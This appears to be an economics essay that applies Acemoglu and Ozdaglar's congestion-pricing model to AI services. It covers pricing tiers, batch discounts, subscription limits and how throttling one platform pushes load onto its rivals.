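A platform can keep to its rule and still set it for its own benefit. *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2005) studies sellers who set prices for routes that slow down with use. In its first example, traffic divides between two routes. If a fraction x of the traffic takes a route, the delay is x²/3 on the first and 2x/3 on the second. The routes can represent two AI services, with each job assumed to be worth 1 to its owner before subtracting the delay.

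| | Share of jobs on the first service | Total value after delay | Sellers' revenue | Owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices | 73% | 0.821 | 0 | 0.821 |
| One seller owns both | 67% | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0 |
| Two rival sellers | 58% | 0.817 | 0.540 | 0.277 |

Without prices, too many jobs go to the first service. A single seller corrects this perfectly. It charges each owner everything the job is worth after the delay, which leaves the owners with nothing. Its revenue therefore equals the total value, so it earns the most by minimizing delay.

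Two rival services charge less than a single one would, so owners keep some of the gain, but total value is lower than with no prices. When the first service raises its price, some jobs move to the second and slow it down. This leaves the first service's remaining customers with a worse alternative, so it can charge them more. Its equilibrium price is 0.61, of which only 0.22 reflects the delay each job causes for others there. The second service also overcharges, but by less, so too many jobs end up on it.

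The loss in this example is about 1% of the best possible value. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that the loss never exceeds one-sixth, however many sellers there are, if prices settle at an equilibrium and an empty service has no delay. Every AI service takes some time even when empty, and for that case the journal version of *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* gives a lower bound of 2√2 − 2, or about 83%, on the share of the best possible value that sellers preserve.

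### Charging more and building less

The single seller in the example is efficient only because all jobs are worth the same. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar leave open the case where users differ, but in that case a platform that maximises profit can charge too much and serve too few requests. Suppose what customers will pay for a request is spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, and capacity for one request costs 2 cents. A platform that maximised total value would charge 2 cents and serve 80% of requests, while one that maximised profit would charge 6 cents and serve 40%.

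The profit-seeking platform would build only half as much capacity. At a price of 2 cents, demand would be twice what its servers could handle, so it could truthfully say that the 6-cent price is needed to prevent overload. Customers can't tell from the price alone whether capacity is scarce because it is expensive to build or because the platform chose to build less.

Selling priority also tempts a platform to make its slow service worse. Besides the priority tiers that Harris and colleagues describe, providers sell slower service at a discount. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic launched batch services at half the normal price for requests that could wait up to 24 hours. Such tiers keep work that can wait out of the way of urgent requests, but a provider can charge more for fast service when the slow service gets worse. In the earlier example of a one-minute and a five-minute tier, the impatient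 agent would pay up to 12 cents more for the fast one. If the slow tier took nine minutes, the agent would pay up to 24 cents more.

Subscriptions have tiers too. In October 2026 Anthropic's two larger individual plans cost $100 and $200 a month, and the company dropped the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to the $200 plan (EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026)). An extra request on such a plan costs nothing until the customer reaches the weekly limit, so paddo calls the limit the real price. One customer paddo cites pays $800 a month for several accounts and estimates that the same tokens would cost about $12,000 through the model interface.

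None of this shows that providers are holding back capacity to raise prices. Anthropic bought computing power in 2026 and raised its limits as it did so, which is evidence against this. The subscriptions suggest that the charge per request is too low to restrain anyone below the cap, which is the opposite of the problem with monopoly pricing.

### Load that moves between platforms

A throttle that protects one platform can overload another. Suppose each job takes a minute on average, and a platform is 80% busy. In the simple queue described earlier, a job then spends an average of five minutes in the system. If a rival's throttle diverts enough requests to make the platform 90% busy, the average rises to ten minutes. If it diverts twice as many, the queue grows without limit. The rival's own service recovers, and none of the added delay falls on it.

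Many customers could easily switch platforms. paddo describes professionals who hold three or four AI subscriptions and says that a cut in Claude's limits encourages them to rely more on Codex. Software that switches providers after a refusal could move the load within seconds, before the second platform could adjust its price.

Prices may also fail to settle. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give an example with two services in which no pair of fixed prices is stable. One service can take all the traffic, while the other slows abruptly once it is full. If their prices are equal and above zero, at least one seller gains by undercutting the other. If one service is cheaper, its seller gains by raising the price towards the rival's. If both are free, the seller of the larger service can charge something, because the smaller one can't take everybody.

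The sellers can still reach an equilibrium by choosing prices at random. In one case that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar calculate, this loses up to about 16% of the best possible value on average, but some combinations of prices can lose nearly all of it. They could not prove a general limit on the average loss. These results matter for AI services because stable prices may not exist when delays rise very steeply, as they do near capacity.

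*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis of commitments observed with noise to games with several leaders and followers. When the noise is small, at least one of the outcomes that commitment could produce without noise usually remains possible, at least approximately. But it may not be the outcome the leaders would have chosen.

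In Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's model, sellers compete on price, so the results do not carry over directly to throttles. A platform that ignores the load it pushes onto others will throttle too much, while one that wants to attract its rivals' customers will throttle too little. Which effect is larger depends on whether an extra customer brings in more revenue than the added congestion costs, and a heavy user on a flat subscription may bring in no extra revenue.
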